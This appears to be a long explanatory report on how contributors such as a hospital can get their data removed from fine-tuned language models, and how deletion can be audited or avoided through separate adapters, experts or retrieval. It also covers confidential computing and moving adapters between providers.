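Suppression may be enough for a contributor whose only worry is that users will see a particular fact, as long as the provider keeps the weights private and users see only written replies. The provider would have to repeat the tests, including indirect questions and repeated attempts, every time it compressed or updated the model. A provider could also use suppression as a stopgap, applying it on the day Mrs Okafor objects and leaving her letter out when it next retrains the model.

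It is not enough if the hospital plans to publish the weights or hand them to someone else. Wang and colleagues' UUE, for example, stores its changes in separate adapters, so anyone with the files can remove them and get the original model back. Refusal training is a poor choice too, since Yoon and colleagues found it far easier to reverse than methods designed for unlearning.

Suppression is also not enough for a contributor whose contract requires the provider to remove the data's influence, or for one that wants to withdraw its methods. Changing the model's weights doesn't delete copies of the data elsewhere in the product. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have paid less attention to coordinating unlearning with deletion from searchable document stores, caches and the saved memory of AI agents. If the hospital's system looks up old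 letters while drafting new ones, it could quote Mrs Okafor's letter even after perfect unlearning.

Repeating a fine-tuning job is usually affordable, so a client whose provider offers "unlearning" should ask why the provider can't retrain from the base model instead. If the provider has already deleted the training file or closed its fine-tuning service, the client may be better off asking it to delete the whole adapter.

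## Can anyone verify that data was used or deleted?

A hospital normally has only its provider's word that the provider has deleted an adapter, retrained without Mrs Okafor's letter, or kept its promise not to train other models on the letters. A contributor can sometimes prove that a model was trained on its data, especially if it prepared before uploading anything. To prove deletion, a provider needs records of how it made the model, because showing the model itself isn't enough.

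### Why a membership score is weak evidence

Suppose the hospital suspects that the provider also trained its general model on the letters. It runs a membership test, and the general model gives Mrs Okafor's letter a surprisingly high probability. The provider replies that discharge letters are formulaic and any good model would predict this one easily.

To answer, the hospital needs the test's false-positive rate, meaning how often it would flag this letter in models that had never trained on it. Researchers measure this rate by training many models without the record being tested. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider can't do this for a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and couldn't afford the training anyway.

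The obvious substitute is to run the test on letters the model can't have seen, such as those written after its release. But newer letters mention newer drugs and events, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict. Al Sahili and colleagues cite research in which a simple word-counting program separated the "used" from the "unused" texts in popular benchmarks almost perfectly, without using the model. On a benchmark without such differences, membership tests often did little better than guessing.

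Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and its unpublished alternatives doesn't prove that the model was trained on the text either. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on everything except the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews and fan sites use the name. Mrs Okafor's details could similarly have reached the provider through an insurer's records.

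Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that membership tests often mistake unused records for training data when they resemble a training record. In their courtroom scenario, an investigator presents a positive test to a judge, and the accused company discredits it by showing how often the test is wrong about similar records. The same objection would apply to letters built from a shared template.

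For a fine-tuned model, an expert with the base model and the complete training file can train comparison models without the letter, which is affordable for a small job. This could settle a dispute about that model, but not one about the provider's general model.

### Planting a random string

A contributor can supply the missing comparison by planting a canary, a code chosen at random. Before uploading its letters, the hospital writes down 1,000 invented reference codes in the same format. It draws one at random, puts it in a letter about a made-up patient and keeps the other 999 out of all its files. Later it tries each of the 1,000 codes in that letter and ranks them by the probability the general model gives them.

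If the model never trained on the chosen code, nothing connects the draw to the model's preferences. The model may like codes that end in 7, but the chosen code was no more likely than the others to end in 7. It therefore comes first with probability 1/1,000, or 0.001. More generally, if the hospital counts any place in the top $k$ of $N$ codes as a positive result, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

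Zhang, Das and colleagues prove this bound and recommend the method. The unused codes replace the comparison models that the hospital couldn't train.

The 0.001 is the chance of this result if the provider is innocent, not the chance that the provider is innocent. If few of the providers tested were guilty, a fair share of the accusations could be false, as with membership tests on a whole town. If a second, separately drawn code also ranked first, the chance of a coincidence would fall to one in a million. Testing many models makes a coincidence more likely. A hospital that tried one code on 50 innocent models would have about a 5% chance of at least one false hit.

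A judge would also want to know that the hospital didn't pick the "planted" code after seeing the ranking. The hospital can deposit the list and the chosen code with a notary before the upload. It could also publish a hash of them, a short string calculated from a file's contents. If anyone altered the file, its hash would change.

A positive result shows that the code reached the model's training data, but not how it got there. A doctor may have pasted the letter into a chatbot, or a contractor may have leaked it. A negative result is even weaker evidence, since the provider's cleaning software may have removed the letter, or the model may have seen the code too few times to memorize it. The hospital can run the same test on its own fine-tuned model, which certainly trained on the code. If that model doesn't rank the code highly either, a negative result from the general model is little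 evidence that it never saw the code.

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words that a model can pick up from its training text. Researchers have detected a watermark in a model when as little as 5% of the training text carried it, but the method suits text written by software, not doctors' letters. The other is a long, unpredictable passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt. This would hardly happen by chance, but the model won't reproduce most individual letters this way.

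### Why the weights can't prove a deletion

Deletion is harder to prove, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. Suppose a batch held Mrs Okafor's letter and one other, and their gradients for a certain weight were 1 and 3, for an average of 2. Two different letters with gradients of 0 and 4 would have the same average, so they would move the weight by the same amount.

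A real substitute batch has to match the original's effect on every weight, at least closely. If the provider can find one for each step that used Mrs Okafor's letter, it can write a second training history that ends in the same model without using the letter. The same weights would then be consistent with both histories, so inspecting them can't show which is true.

Larger batches make substitution easier because averages over many records vary less. Thudi and colleagues tried substitution on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They sampled random batches that excluded a chosen image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones was about a millionth.

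They conclude that "unlearned" can only describe a procedure, and that an auditor has to check whether the provider carried it out. This applies even to methods with a mathematical guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the provider ran that method.

A model's behaviour still matters despite this argument. If a model still recites Mrs Okafor's letter after the provider claims to have deleted it, or still ranks a deleted canary first out of 1,000, something has gone wrong. But passing such tests doesn't establish that the deletion took place.

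### What tests of deletion found in 2026

In *Auditing Machine Unlearning* (June 2026), Ye, Zhu and colleagues tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets, which included news articles and skin-cancer images. Their audit is based on the idea of a "proof of ignorance" and doesn't need a retrained model for comparison or any change to the original training.

In the audit by Ye and colleagues, unlearning methods based on retraining or further fine-tuning passed. Methods that deliberately worsen the model's performance on the deleted data failed and also damaged the model. Methods that calculate a correction to the weights from the curvature of the loss (Fisher and Hessian methods) failed too, including those with a formal certificate. Ye and colleagues report that the audit withstood fake unlearning, in which a provider only pretends to delete the data, and that it also works on large language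 models.

A second audit, published in July, had similar findings on the Hessian methods but different ones on fine-tuning. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) included a random half of a pool of candidate records in training, unlearned them, and tried to work out from the final model which records those were. The more often they were right, the higher the minimum ε they could establish for the unlearning method. As in certified removal, an ε of zero would mean perfect deletion.

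| Method | Minimum ε, images | Minimum ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian correction | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | not tested |

The Hessian certificate's guarantee never applied to the image network, because the network's loss does not have the shape the certificate assumes. A language model's loss would not have that shape either. A client shown such a certificate should ask whether its assumptions hold for the client's own model.

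The two audits probably disagree about fine-tuning because they set different standards. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give their auditor the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, which makes small traces easier to find. But their audit is still too insensitive for a pass to be strong evidence of deletion. Model clipping scored about zero even when they set its permitted ε to 100,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The audit also has to repeat training and unlearning at least 60 times, so it can expose a bad method but can't check whether a provider deleted one particular letter.

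Simpler tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is. Sun, Wei and Zou (2026), in *SMI*, prove that membership tests make it look better, because a model represents unlearned records differently from records it never saw. Chen, Szyller and colleagues, in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add to Feng and colleagues' criticism of optimised prompts. They show that a related attack, which feeds the model optimised numbers in place of words, could make the model produce any information.

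A provider can also build the evidence into the model. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers demonstrate deletion with the score

$$G = \text{average over tokens of } \left[\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}\right]$$

A high $G$ on the deleted records and a $G$ near zero on the rest would show that the provider had treated the deleted records differently. Eight of the eleven methods tested on a set of invented authors already met this standard. For the other three, the model was trained directly to raise $G$ to 6 on the deleted records, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average.

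This is poor evidence for a suspicious client. The provider calculates the score itself, and a low probability for the letter's wording doesn't mean that the letter no longer influences the model. The full system still uses the original model to draft every reply, and the software rejects drafts that score too high. A provider could therefore present good audit figures while still running a model trained on Mrs Okafor's letter.

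An outsider who can query a model closely enough to check a deletion may also learn about other people's data. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) make this point in the title of their paper, *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*.

### Can a provider fake the training log?

If the model's behaviour can't show whether data was used or deleted, the auditor needs a log of the training run, with the batches and the checkpoints between them. The auditor can pick some steps, repeat them and check whether the resulting weights match the logged checkpoints.

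Rerunning a training step on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Thudi and colleagues' substitute batches would go undetected if these rounding differences were large enough. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the differences and found that the errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger than those in honest ones. An auditor who sets a strict tolerance would catch the known forgeries.

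A more careful provider can cheat without leaving errors to find. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that retrains on only the remaining letters but picks batches whose gradients resemble those of the deleted ones. Its log is accurate and contains none of the deleted letters, but they still have some influence on the new model because the provider used them to choose the batches. The same method defeats checks in which the data owner plants mislabelled records, requests their deletion and tests whether the model still makes the planted mistakes.

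The auditor can make this much harder by choosing the random seed that decides the batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a cryptographic proof with built-in defences against both published ways of picking substitutes. A provider would gain almost nothing by going to this trouble over one letter in 50,000, but it might have a reason to if a manufacturer withdrew the maintenance records that made the model valuable.

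### What it costs to audit the procedure

| Evidence | Cost | What the client still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and hashes | Little storage, but the provider must start logging before training; a full check means repeating the run | That the log was honest when the provider made it |
| Retraining by an independent auditor | One more fine-tuning job, plus access to the base model and remaining data | The auditor, who can read everyone's letters |
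| Trusted hardware | Special processors and software adapted to them | The chip maker, and the program that runs on the chip |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Far more computation than the training itself | That the proof covers the right data and the model actually in use |

X's replay system is an example of the first kind. It logs each small batch and hashes the training plan, the logs and the finished model. If the provider gives the hospital those hashes on the day of training, it can't quietly rewrite the files later. But the hospital can't tell from a hash whether the provider left something out of the log before hashing it.

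Trusted hardware runs the training in a sealed part of the processor, which signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Cryptographic proofs let the client check a long calculation without repeating it, and zero-knowledge versions do this without revealing the data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that both methods can reduce the permitted error to zero. This prevents the provider from forging training steps, but it can still use carefully chosen batches unless the proof also covers how it chose them.

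For an ordinary fine-tuning job, an independent auditor is probably the most practical choice. The auditor would start from the agreed base model, leave out Mrs Okafor's letter, fix the seed and train the replacement adapter on its own machines, so nobody would have to judge the provider's log. This is harder when ten hospitals have pooled their letters, because the other nine must agree to let the auditor see theirs.

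All these audits cover only the training runs the provider declares. A copy of the letters on another server, or a second model trained on them, would not appear in any log or proof.

### What a certificate of destruction can attest

Some contracts, such as Thinking Machines Lab's, require a certificate of destruction, a signed statement whose value depends on how specific it is. A useful certificate would list the hash of every deleted file, including the uploaded letters, the adapter, every checkpoint and any merged copies. It would also list the systems the provider deleted them from, the deletion dates and the date the last backup expires. If the provider retrained the model, the certificate could also identify the base model, the reduced training file and the new adapter, so that an auditor could repeat the retraining.

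The provider can honestly certify all of that because it describes the provider's own actions. It can't certify that no employee or subcontractor kept a copy, only that it looked and found none. Nor can it certify from tests alone that a model still in use has lost the letter's influence. Somebody can investigate the statement "We deleted the adapter with this hash on 3 March", but not "the model has forgotten your data".

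A certificate also gives the client something to rely on in court if a planted code later turns up in another of the provider's models. The hospital should draw its codes before the first upload, since it can't add them to a dataset that the provider has already used.

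## Can contributed data be kept out of shared weights?

Once weights have been trained on Mrs Okafor's letter along with everyone else's, removing her letter's influence is difficult, and so is proving that it is gone. A provider can avoid both problems by keeping each contributor's influence in a separate component that it can delete. The component can be an adapter, an expert (a larger block of weights inside a model) or a collection of documents in a database.

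### One adapter per client

The provider trains a separate LoRA adapter for each client and leaves the base model unchanged. When the hospital leaves, the provider deletes the hospital's adapter and checkpoints, and no other client's model changes. If only Mrs Okafor objects, the provider retrains the hospital's adapter on the other 49,999 letters. SISA and S3T apply the same idea within a single dataset.

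Storage is cheap. At two bytes per weight, a thousand adapters with 44 million weights each would need 88 gigabytes.

The separation depends on the server applying the right adapter to each request. A bug that attached the hospital's adapter to another client's requests would let that client query it. Everyone in the hospital uses the same adapter, so a clerk's queries could reveal letters the clerk isn't allowed to read.

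The main drawback is that no client benefits from another's data. A small clinic with 2,000 letters may get a poor adapter. It could pool its letters with nine hospitals and share one adapter, but then withdrawing one member's letters would require retraining that adapter.

### One expert per contributor

FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is designed to learn from several contributors' data while letting them withdraw it easily. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward parts per layer, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to some of them. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data.

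Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, had each data owner train an expert separately:

1. Everyone starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and was pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. The owner adds a second expert to each layer, copied from the public one, and trains it on private data. The public expert and the attention parts stay frozen.
3. The owner also trains a router vector for the expert. It starts as the average of vectors that represent the owner's documents.
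4. The owner shares the expert and its router vector, but not the data. Whoever assembles the final model puts all the experts and vectors together without further training.

For an input vector $x$, each layer then computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \text{softmax}(r_i \cdot x)\, M_i(x)$$

where $M_i$ is an expert and $r_i$ its router vector. The router picks the $k$ experts whose vectors best match $x$ and averages their outputs, giving better matches more weight. Each private expert also gets a small handicap, because in training it competed only against the public expert and never against the other owners' experts.

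The experts can be combined because each private expert is trained alongside the same frozen public expert. Without this, the average score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The full model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token. It combines the public expert with seven others, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The researchers acted as all seven data owners, using datasets such as news, code and Reddit posts to stand in for private collections.

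| Test | Public model | Matching expert alone | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| General multiple choice | 68.7 | – | 70.8 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The averages in their tables rise by less, from 42.4 to 52.4 (24%) for the full model and from 36.9 to 47.8 (30%) for the four-expert version. Mathematics and code, where the public model was very weak, account for about half of the full model's gain.

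When the researchers removed the news expert to test withdrawal, the model got worse at writing news but stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said that data owners could opt out "without any major damage at inference time", meaning when the finished model is in use (Ai2, 2025).

The experiment differs from the hospital's case in the amount of data and the type of training. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on about 2,000 times as many tokens as the hospital's letters contain, using continued pretraining on large collections of text rather than fine-tuning on examples of a task.

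#### Can the expert leak?

An owner that shares an expert is sharing weights trained on its data. Shi and colleagues tested whether this data could be extracted, using 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it write 256 more, ten times per document. A document counted as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original.

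The attack extracted 1.6% of the documents from the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with that expert included. It also produced matches for 0.1% of them from the public model, which was not trained on them, because some documents are predictable from their openings. Anyone who downloads the combined model can run one expert without the other private ones, so 1.6% is the safer estimate of the risk to a data owner.

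Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper bound for their own datasets, because the mathematics collection was the smallest and its expert made three passes through it. A hospital's data could leak at higher rates, because the test counted only long passages, and a diagnosis or phone number is much easier to reproduce. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

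#### The Danish project

Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (July 2026) describes how Danish Foundation Models, a publicly funded research project, built on FlexOlmo without Ai2's involvement. Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies hold text that would improve Danish-language models, but often can't share it. The project wants these institutions to train experts separately and let users download only the ones they need.

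Each FlexOlmo expert adds 4.33 billion weights, which was too many for this plan. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) shrank the experts by subtracting the public expert's weights from a private expert's and keeping only the strongest components of the difference, which gives something like a LoRA adapter. Their best model had 10.75 billion weights and an average score of 47.18, compared with 33.27 billion and 45.46 for the version with full-size experts. The creative-writing expert worked best with 23.3 million weights, but the mathematics expert still needed 2.97 billion and lost a little accuracy.

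These results come from six of FlexOlmo's published experts, not from Danish records. Pirchert and colleagues suggest that owners could also train small experts from the start, which would suit a hospital better, but they didn't test this.

### When does removing an expert remove the data?

Shi and colleagues claim that removing an owner's module "guarantees complete removal of its associated data". In the basic version of FlexOlmo, this is true of the remaining model, because no other part has trained on the owner's data. Deleting the expert and its router vector leaves the model that would have existed if the owner had never joined. One hospital can leave a group of ten without affecting the other nine experts. If Mrs Okafor objects, her hospital can retrain its own expert without seeing other hospitals' letters.

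An optional step to improve the router weakens the guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier on its private data and uses it to pick similar documents from the public collection. The developers then tune all the router vectors together on those documents. After an owner leaves, the remaining vectors are still influenced by which public texts resembled its data, though this probably reveals little beyond the data's subject. To remove that influence, the developers can tune the router again without that owner's selection. They can also skip the step entirely, which lowers the full model's score by about one point (from 52.4 to 51.3).

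The problem is larger in BAR, a related Ai2 method for the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the shared parts no longer worked. A tool-use expert trained with those parts frozen scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training. When some of them could change, the expert scored 46.4. BAR therefore lets each expert's training change shared parts, averages the changed versions, and trains the router on examples from every domain.

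With four private experts, averaging keeps a quarter of the change that each expert's training made to the shared parts, and deleting an expert leaves that quarter in place. The developers could average again without the departing owner's version and retrain the router, but only if they had kept the other versions. BAR is meant for upgrading one skill at a time, so the leftover change doesn't defeat its purpose. But fine-tuning on discharge letters is closer to BAR's training than to FlexOlmo's. Freezing the shared parts failed for tool use because the expert had to learn new special tokens. Discharge letters don't need new tokens, so freezing might still work for the hospital.

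Deleting an expert from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model does not withdraw contributed data. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) shows that the data to be forgotten activates several experts in the DeepSeek and Qwen models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a model trained to direct hazardous knowledge into removable experts, but the researchers still did a light round of unlearning after removing them.

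The guarantee also doesn't cover copies. Pirchert and colleagues made their small experts from published weights, without the training data or Ai2's involvement. If one of the original owners had then withdrawn, both the full-size expert and the smaller one derived from it would still be on other people's computers.

### Keeping the documents in a database

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. Software splits the letters into passages, calculates a vector that represents the meaning of each, and stores the passages and vectors. When a doctor asks for a draft, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the prompt. The model uses them only for that reply.

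The hospital can withdraw Mrs Okafor's letter by deleting its passages and vectors, so that later drafts can't draw on it. Logs, caches and backups need the same treatment as before. The provider also must not fine-tune a model on earlier drafts, since they may quote the letter.

Retrieval can also apply different rules to different users. Shi and colleagues mention coding assistants, whose suggestions should depend on which of a company's files an engineer is allowed to see. A database can check permission for each document, which an adapter trained on all the files can't do.

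If those checks fail, the leak is worse than most leaks from weights. An attacker who queries a fine-tuned model has to work to extract a record and may get a wrong version, whereas a database with faulty permissions returns the exact text of whatever matches the query. Permissions could fail if ten hospitals shared a database and one search left out the filter for the user's hospital, or if a doctor changed departments and kept the old access. The search software has to enforce the rules before any text reaches the model, because telling the model to keep certain passages secret does not control access.

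Retrieval is better at supplying facts than at teaching a skill. A few sample letters in the prompt may convey the house style, but they won't replace what a model can learn from training on 50,000. The hospital could combine retrieval with fine-tuning by training an adapter on letters stripped of identifying details and keeping the facts about each patient in a database.

### Protecting the letters during training

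Even if an adapter can be deleted later, the provider can still read the letters while training it. Federated learning, confidential computing and training on the hospital's own machines each reduce that exposure.

#### Federated learning

In federated learning, the letters stay at each hospital and only weight changes travel. A central server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital $i$ trains it briefly on its own letters and returns the change $\Delta_i$, and the server averages the changes from all ten:

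$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \Delta_i$$

The process then repeats for many rounds.

The hospital still has to trust whoever sees its changes, because those changes can reveal text. For a single token, every row of a weight matrix's gradient is a multiple of the input vector $x$. Anyone who sees that gradient learns $x$ up to a scale factor, and in the first layer $x$ largely identifies the token. Averaging over many letters can hide the token, but not reliably. Shi and colleagues note that federated learning remains open to privacy attacks on what the participants exchange. Encryption can hide each hospital's change from the server, and differential privacy can limit what the change reveals.

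Neither the separation nor the encryption stops the finished model from memorizing letters. Withdrawing a hospital's data is also hard, because from the second round on, each hospital trains a model that already reflects the other nine. Subtracting one hospital's changes would not remove its influence on the others' changes. Shi and colleagues add that the overhead of keeping participants synchronized and the loss of performance have limited federated training of language models.

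#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a hospital use a provider's processors while hiding the letters from the provider. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware encrypts the working memory with keys that the provider's software never has, and also encrypts traffic between the processors. Before sending anything, the hospital asks for an attestation, which is the hardware's signed statement of which program is running.

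The slowdown is modest. On a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors, protected training was 10–13% slower. Running finished models was about 1–3% slower, or 30–40% slower in badly configured set-ups. These measurements come from employees of Confidential.ai, a company in this business, who did not test security.

The security record is much less reassuring:

- Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. With it they extracted the keys Intel's hardware uses for attestation. They could then pass Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection at all.
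- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, made a small circuit board that someone can install in minutes. It makes the processor read old data as if it were current, and it can forge Intel attestations.
- *Mior* (2026) needs no physical access. A malicious provider can use software alone to read or change the protected memory of AMD machines, or to forge their attestations.
- *SKYFALL* also uses software, in this case to recover data from inside AMD processors.
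- SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. A client can check a genuine protected server and still end up encrypting its data for a different, malicious machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their products protect against, so Chuang and colleagues conclude that users must be able to trust their cloud provider. But the reason to buy the technology is to avoid having to trust the provider. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack.

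Confidential computing still helps protect data from a curious employee or another customer on the same server. But the hospital has to trust the chip makers, the people with access to the building, and the training program itself. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Training in encrypted memory also doesn't reduce how much an adapter memorizes.

#### The hospital's own machines

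If the hospital downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own computers, no provider receives the letters. The hospital can delete the adapter itself and knows where it has put the copies.

A hospital that trains in-house still has to trust its own staff, the training software and the maker of the base model. The tampered models that Zhang and colleagues built could leak a client's fine-tuning queries, but only to someone who could send prompts to the finished model. A hospital can block that route by letting only its own doctors use the model, on a network closed to outsiders. Training in-house doesn't stop one of those doctors from extracting a letter, and it gives no protection once the hospital publishes the weights.

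The hospital needs equipment and skilled staff, though small models have reduced this need. In August 2026, Danish Foundation Models released Mimir, an open model with 1 billion weights that runs on a laptop. *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models* (Lundgreen, 2026) reports that Mimir matches OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on Danish-language tests.

### What separation costs

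FlexOlmo lost fairly little accuracy by keeping the data apart. In the four-expert experiment, it scored 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used about twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore half as much data, that model scored 46.3.

Combining the experts also produced a gain that separate adapters would have missed. On the general multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7 and each of the seven private experts scored lower on its own, but the combined model scored 70.8.

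Ten hospitals might not see the same benefit. FlexOlmo's experts covered different subjects, so the router could easily choose between them. Discharge letters from ten hospitals would produce similar router vectors, and Shi and colleagues found that experts with similar vectors were harder to combine. Hospitals with different specialities, such as cancer care and orthopaedics, would be better candidates.

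The compute needed to run the model grows with each contributor. A token passes through 20 billion weights in FlexOlmo, compared with 7 billion in the public model. In BAR, moving to a new base model means retraining every expert, so each owner must still have its data and be willing to use it again.

Sharing an expert also shares its owner's know-how, such as a manufacturer's way of predicting failures. The operator could restrict the expert to authorised users, but anyone with the weights could switch it on. A firm whose methods are its main asset is better off with a private adapter, even if that means learning nothing from its competitors.

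## Can a client take a fine-tuned model to another provider?

A private adapter is useful only while the client has somewhere to run it. If the provider raises its prices, closes its service or retires the base model, the hospital will want to switch providers and may want to take several things with it.

| What the client may want to move | In the hospital's case | Does it work with a different base model? |
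|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 50,000 letters, with the notes they came from | Yes, by fine-tuning again |
| The weights | The adapter, or a merged model | A merged model needs no other base; an adapter needs converting |
| The learned behaviour | The way the model drafts letters | Partly, by training a new model on the old one's outputs |
| The training records | Settings, test cases and logs | Test cases yes; settings only as a starting point |

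The dataset is the easiest part to move because any provider's software can read text. A hospital that keeps its training file can fine-tune another model whenever it likes, for the price of a new job. The test cases matter almost as much, because without them the hospital can't tell whether the new model is as good as the old one.

### Why an adapter needs its own base model

In a LoRA adapter, the matrix $A$ picks out certain patterns in the input vector $x$, and $B$ turns them into a correction to the base model's output. Training fits both matrices to the vectors that one base model produces. Another model may use vectors of a different length, and an adapter built for 4,096 numbers can't process 5,120. Even if the lengths match, the 200th number in $x$ means something different in each model, so the correction would make little sense. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language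 Models* (2025) gives the same two reasons why adapters are hard to move between models.

A newer version of the same base model is a closer match, but the adapter may still not work well on it. *ReLoRA* (2026) describes attaching an old adapter to several updated versions of Llama-3.1-8B without retraining the adapter. The results depended on what the updates had changed. The adapter did best on the version that had gone through the longest series of updates, so a client can't assume that an adapter will work better on a version with fewer updates.

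If the base model is open-weight, the hospital can download the same version and run its adapter with it on another provider's servers or its own, as far as the model's licence allows. It should keep a copy of the base model in case the download disappears. If the base model is closed, like GPT-4.1, the adapter would be useless even if OpenAI handed it over, because the hospital has no copy of GPT-4.1 to attach it to.

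### Converting an adapter

*Trans-LoRA* (2024) describes a way to transfer an adapter's effect to a different base model. Software generates artificial examples of the task, a second program filters them, and a new adapter on the new base model learns to imitate the old one. The new adapter performed as well as or better than both the old adapter and the new base model on its own. The method needs almost none of the original data, but generating the examples takes extra computing, and in a few cases they did not match the task.

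*TiTok* (2025) also uses synthetic text, but trains the new adapter on the tokens that matter most. It finds them by comparing the old base model with and without its adapter, token by token. In a discharge letter, these might be the department's preferred phrases rather than common words that any model would predict.

The client has to choose LoRA-X before fine-tuning, because it restricts the adapter during training to the main directions of the base model's own weights. This restriction lets software later project the adapter onto matching directions in another model. *GRAFT* (2026) points out that LoRA-X can't move an ordinary adapter unless someone first retrains it under the restriction, using the original data, which the adapter's makers may never have released. *GRAFT*'s own method uses an old adapter only as the starting point for training on new data.

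*Order-Level Attention Similarity* proposes an adapter that can be moved to another model without retraining. The adapter takes as input a summary of how strongly the model connects each word to the others, which is similar across models. But this summary mainly captures grammar, so the adapter would probably transfer little of what the hospital's model learned about aftercare.

A hospital that still has its letters doesn't need any of these methods, since it can fine-tune the new base model directly. They are more useful to someone who has an adapter but not the data, such as one hospital in a group of ten. Synthetic examples can carry traces of the original letters, as the artificial Enron emails did. An OpenAI customer can't convert its adapter because it never receives it.

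### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers have until January 6, 2027.

A fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is retired. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both retire on January 14, so a model fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 on January 6 would last eight days. OpenAI had already set October 23, 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini in its retirement schedule, *Deprecations*.

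OpenAI announced the January 14 date on October 14, giving customers three months' notice. Under its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. It gave the full six months for GPT-5. OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule for the shorter notice. Customers had known since May that fine-tuning was ending, but not how soon their existing models would stop working.

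In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money and computing spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would go to waste. The weights will go to waste. OpenAI recommends replacing the model with GPT-6 Luna, which has not been fine-tuned on the customer's data. Because Luna is much newer, it may still draft good letters if the prompt contains a few samples. OpenAI advises customers to compare both models on typical requests before switching.

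A client that kept its test cases on Evals, OpenAI's testing platform, had to move those too. OpenAI made Evals read-only and scheduled its shutdown for November 30, 2026, six weeks before the shutdown of the models the client might have been testing there.

Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running for a while, but this doesn't give them a copy of the model.

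### Other providers' exit terms

Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. It will run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI will, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, its smaller variants and o4-mini will run for a year after Microsoft stops training them.

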